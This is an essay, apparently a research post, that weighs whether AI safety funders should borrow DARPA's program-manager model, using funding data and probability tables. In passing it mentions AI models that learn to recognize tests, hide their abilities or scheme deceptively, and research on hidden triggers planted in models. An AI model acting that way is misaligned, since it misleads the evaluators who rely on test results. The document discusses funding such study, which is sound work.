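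DARPA has dominated funding in some fields too, as Licklider's office did in computing. But researchers it rejected could often try NSF or one of the armed services, which chose projects differently. AI safety researchers would benefit from the same variety of funders, even if Coefficient Giving's grantmakers are very good.

The lack of a guaranteed customer matters less than it first appears. The economist David Mowery argued that the military's role as a single customer was essential to DARPA's success. Azoulay and colleagues reply that the military now buys only a small fraction of the computers and chips that it relies on DARPA to influence, so DARPA's clear mission matters more than having a single customer. An AI safety funder is in a similar position, but it lacks DARPA's link to a department with a very large budget.

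### Who has the ideas and who controls the work

Azoulay and colleagues map research funders by where the ideas come from and who controls the work:

| | Researchers supply the ideas | The funder sets a mission |
|---|---|---|
| **Researchers control the work** | Howard Hughes Medical Institute, some NIH and NSF programs | Gates Foundation, Chan Zuckerberg Initiative |
| **The funder controls the work** | Venture capital | DARPA and ARPA-E |

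Coefficient Giving mostly works like the Gates Foundation. *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), published under its former name, Open Philanthropy, offered about $40 million for work in 21 areas. It marked the areas the organization favored most and said that proposals in a few others would be held to a higher standard. It also acknowledged that the list leaned towards subjects the evaluators knew. But researchers proposed their own projects within each area. The newer Project Tailwind goes further by listing initiatives the organization wants someone to found, but the founders would still run them.

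The Transformative AI Fund is closer to the Howard Hughes model, since it expects many of its best grants to fund work it would not have known to ask for. Manifund compares its regrantors to early investors in startups, but the investors on the map stay closely involved in the work, while regrantors don't have to. None of these funders clearly belongs in DARPA's corner of the map, although the OpenAI Foundation's formal methods job might.

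Karnofsky preferred this distance from grantees. He wrote that once a plan looked sensible, Open Philanthropy tended to give support "with no strings attached, in case plans change." His approach therefore requires the donor to trust the program officer and the officer to trust the grantee. DARPA's leaders also trust their program managers, but the managers use that trust to keep control over the teams.

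Funding without conditions works better for separate projects than for ones that have to fit together. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers influence grantees by encouraging them to be more ambitious and by deciding whether to renew their grants. But a renewal may be two or three years away, while a DARPA manager can step in after the next quarterly report.

### Does AI safety meet the conditions?

Azoulay and colleagues name three conditions for using the ARPA model. The mission needs measurable goals, the technology should be young with a lot of room to improve, and frictions should be keeping good ideas from being used. AI safety is too broad to meet or fail these conditions as a whole, so it is better to test each kind of work separately.

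Azoulay and colleagues doubt that the ARPA model suits the US government's BRAIN Initiative because nobody can practically measure how well scientists understand the brain. Interpretability research has the same problem, since understanding of a neural network is just as hard to measure. But a program manager could set a narrower goal, such as finding 90 percent of the hidden triggers that another team had planted in a set of models. IARPA's TrojAI program worked on that kind of problem, and Open Philanthropy wanted more standard tests to address the same difficulty with measurement. The danger is that researchers get very good at finding planted triggers but learn little about harmful behavior that arises by itself.

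Interpretability is young. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy noted that the field had few practical uses and rarely beat methods that don't look inside the model. That leaves a lot of room to improve, but it may also mean the field needs basic research, for which Azoulay and colleagues consider the ARPA model unsuitable. The evidence that the field faces frictions is mixed. Google DeepMind and Anthropic use tools from Neuronpedia, a project whose first funding was $2,500 from Manifund regrantors, so useful results can reach companies quickly. But a company has little reason to pay for a tool that mainly helps outsiders criticize its models.

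**Evaluations**, which test what AI systems can do or tend to do, fit the first condition best because they produce numbers. One Manifund regrantor gave $190,000 towards a set of about 3,600 questions that measures a model's knowledge of dangerous subjects. A manager can easily set milestones for work like this. But a higher score on a test of safe behavior might only mean the model has learned to recognize tests. Open Philanthropy also asked for research on whether models can hide their abilities.

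Parts of this field are past the early stage. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive scheming, has grown from eight people to about forty and has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic. This is good evidence that evaluators can find users, which weakens the case for a DARPA-style funder. There is still a case for one, because companies are unlikely to pay generously for a test that might delay their product.

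Field-building means training people and starting organizations, and some of its results can be counted. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025) cites a training program's report that more than 80 percent of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. But the program admits only 4 to 7 percent of applicants, and people that strong and interested might well have found such jobs anyway. The figure also doesn't measure the quality of their research.

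The second condition hardly applies to field-building, since there is no technology to improve. The third applies well, because people who want to start an organization may face months of uncertain fundraising while a safe job is available. That is a good reason to give small grants quickly, but it doesn't justify supervising the new organization like a DARPA contractor.

The ARPA model could suit some evaluation research and the more practical parts of interpretability. It is a poor fit for field-building, although giving individual funders discretion over small grants may still be useful there.

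### Taking one part of the model

Azoulay and colleagues suspect that discretion in choosing projects works better when managers can also change those projects later. This is because the ability to stop projects is worth more to a funder that takes more risk. Suppose a funder makes ten grants of $1 million, each with a 10 percent chance of success, and can spot the failures halfway through. It would expect nine failures, and stopping them would save $4.5 million. If each grant had a 90 percent chance of success, the funder would expect one failure and save $500,000, one-ninth as much.

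DARPA and its imitators save far less than this. ARPA-E ended at most 11 percent of its projects early, and ending one project in ten at the halfway point saves 5 percent of the budget. Most of the benefit would have to come from changing projects, so the claim that the parts belong together is reasonable but unproven.

Freedom for grantees may also work best alongside other practices, such as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's five years of funding. AI safety funders often give grantees freedom but fund them for less time. Open Philanthropy, for example, expected the individual projects in its 2025 call to last six months to two years. A researcher who will soon need a renewal is not very free to work on something that will probably fail.

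Azoulay and colleagues also warn that the more freedom an agency gives its staff, the more its results depend on their talent. This is especially relevant to Coefficient Giving, whose AI safety commitments are growing about sixfold from 2024 to 2026. Manifund counts 43 staff on its AI-focused grant teams, so $1 billion comes to roughly $23 million per person. Cutting approval steps during this growth lets good grantmakers do more but leaves fewer chances to notice a bad decision. Coefficient Giving argues that transformative AI may arrive within a few years and that slow decisions can also do harm. That is a fair reason to accept more mistakes, provided it looks for them afterwards.

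Accountability is a related problem. At an ARPA agency, program staff answer to a director, who has to defend the budget to Congress. Coefficient Giving's staff answer to its leadership and donors, and its public record is incomplete. Manifund reports that as of November 2026, Coefficient Giving's public grants database did not include the funder's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for the research organization Resolution, though Coefficient Giving had announced it.

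Independent evaluators can help, but they have to start again whenever the people running a fund change. The charity evaluator Giving What We Can explains in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it can't use its assessment of the Long-Term Future Fund to judge that fund's successor. Fixed terms like DARPA's would cause this problem every few years.

Researchers may also be less willing to share unpublished ideas with funds whose evaluators do AI safety work themselves, since an evaluator could be a rival. DARPA reduces this problem by having its managers leave their previous jobs, though most eventually return to the field.

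### How many programs it takes to get a hit

A hits-based funder also needs enough attempts. If each program independently has probability p of a great success, the chance that n programs produce none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Benjamin Reinhardt's estimate for DARPA puts p at 5 to 10 percent, which gives:

| Number of programs | Chance of no hit if p = 5% | Chance of no hit if p = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 73% |
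| 10 | 60% | 35% |
| 33 | 18% | 3% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.003% |

DARPA has about a hundred managers, so it will almost certainly have some successes, but most individual managers won't have any. Even an excellent manager who runs three programs will probably leave without one.

This makes it very hard to identify good grantmakers by their results. If two grantmakers run ten programs each, one with a 10 percent chance of success per program and the other with 5 percent, the better one will have more successes only 48 percent of the time. They will tie 35 percent of the time, and the worse one will be ahead the remaining 17 or 18 percent. If a foundation waited for successes before renewing contracts, luck would largely determine whom it kept, so it has to judge people by their reasoning and by earlier signs of progress.

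The number of grants can also give a false sense of safety. Manifund's regrantors have made 331 grants, but most are tiny compared with a DARPA program. ARPA-E might spend $30 million on one program with ten teams. At that price, Coefficient Giving's $1 billion would fund about 33 programs, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $63 million would fund two. Small grants may have a better chance of success per dollar in a young field, but nobody has shown that they succeed at DARPA's rate.

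The programs are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose a hundred AI safety programs all rely on the same assumption about how future AI will work, and it has a 50 percent chance of being true. If it is true, each program has a 20 percent chance of success. If it is false, they all fail. Each program still has a 10 percent chance overall, but the chance that all hundred fail is 50 percent, compared with almost zero if they were independent. Safeguarded AI showed how quickly such an assumption can fail. A funder that wants at least one success should back people who disagree about where AI is going, which is easier when several individuals each control some of the money.

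### What remains if funders borrow only the trust

Advocates of individual grantmaking can accept nearly all of these differences. They only want funders to let a knowledgeable person approve a grant without first convincing a committee, and they think DARPA shows that a serious institution can work this way. They can reply that they never wanted its military customers, quarterly reports or control over researchers.

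The best examples for this reply are grants that no committee would have seen, because nobody had submitted a proposal. In 2023 Joel Becker, a Manifund regrantor, learned that the researcher Rob Long wanted to study AI consciousness but wasn't sure whether to ask for support. Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of Long's time. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and carried out welfare evaluations of one of Anthropic's models.

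*Regranting in 2026* argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional's last $100,000, because each person knows of a few good opportunities that others have missed. This is a sensible argument for having many small grantmakers, but a weak one for giving one person $30 million a year, since the advantage should shrink as that person runs out of opportunities they know especially well.

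Manifund's main evidence is weaker. Four regrantors gave $143,000 in 2023 to help start the research group Timaeus, which later merged with Resolution. Manifund calculates that their stake would now be worth $7.6 million, more than its whole regranting budget to date. But Manifund bases this figure on the size of Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution, so the figure measures whether the regrantors anticipated another funder's decision. Research that both funders overrated would still count as a success. And since four people backed Timaeus, the grant is not a clear case of one person seeing what everyone else missed.

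The reply also weakens DARPA as a precedent. A DARPA manager forms a judgment over months of visiting researchers and designing a program, and has to defend it to the agency's leaders. If a funder does none of this, DARPA's record is only weak evidence that the rest of the model will work.

This weakens the strong version of the argument, which says that AI safety funders should copy the whole model. It assumes that giving program managers freedom would work as well in AI safety as it does at DARPA, which is plausible for some technical research and doubtful for the rest. The largest funders can probably hire capable people, but they can't quickly tell from results whom to keep. They also have enough money to reproduce the other parts of the model, but have mostly chosen not to so far. The strong version is therefore a proposal for a new kind of AI safety funder, and it can't justify how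 current ones work.

The weak version, that individuals should be able to make some grants a committee would turn down, is easier to defend. A few grants plausibly do most of the good, though a list of successes can't establish this. Committees that average scores may well reject such grants, but a group can avoid averaging, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund does. The premise that a well-chosen expert will find more of these grants is most convincing when the expert knows something others don't, as Becker did. Whether the gains outweigh the mistakes depends on each funder's checks, which vary widely.

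AI safety funders could test the weak version themselves. Lightcone Commons has imported applications from Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund, so judges working in different ways have access to many of the same proposals. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) could provide a panel for comparison. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60 alignment projects from more than 800 applications. Comparing their choices and the results would teach these funders much more about individual judgment in AI safety than they can learn from DARPA.
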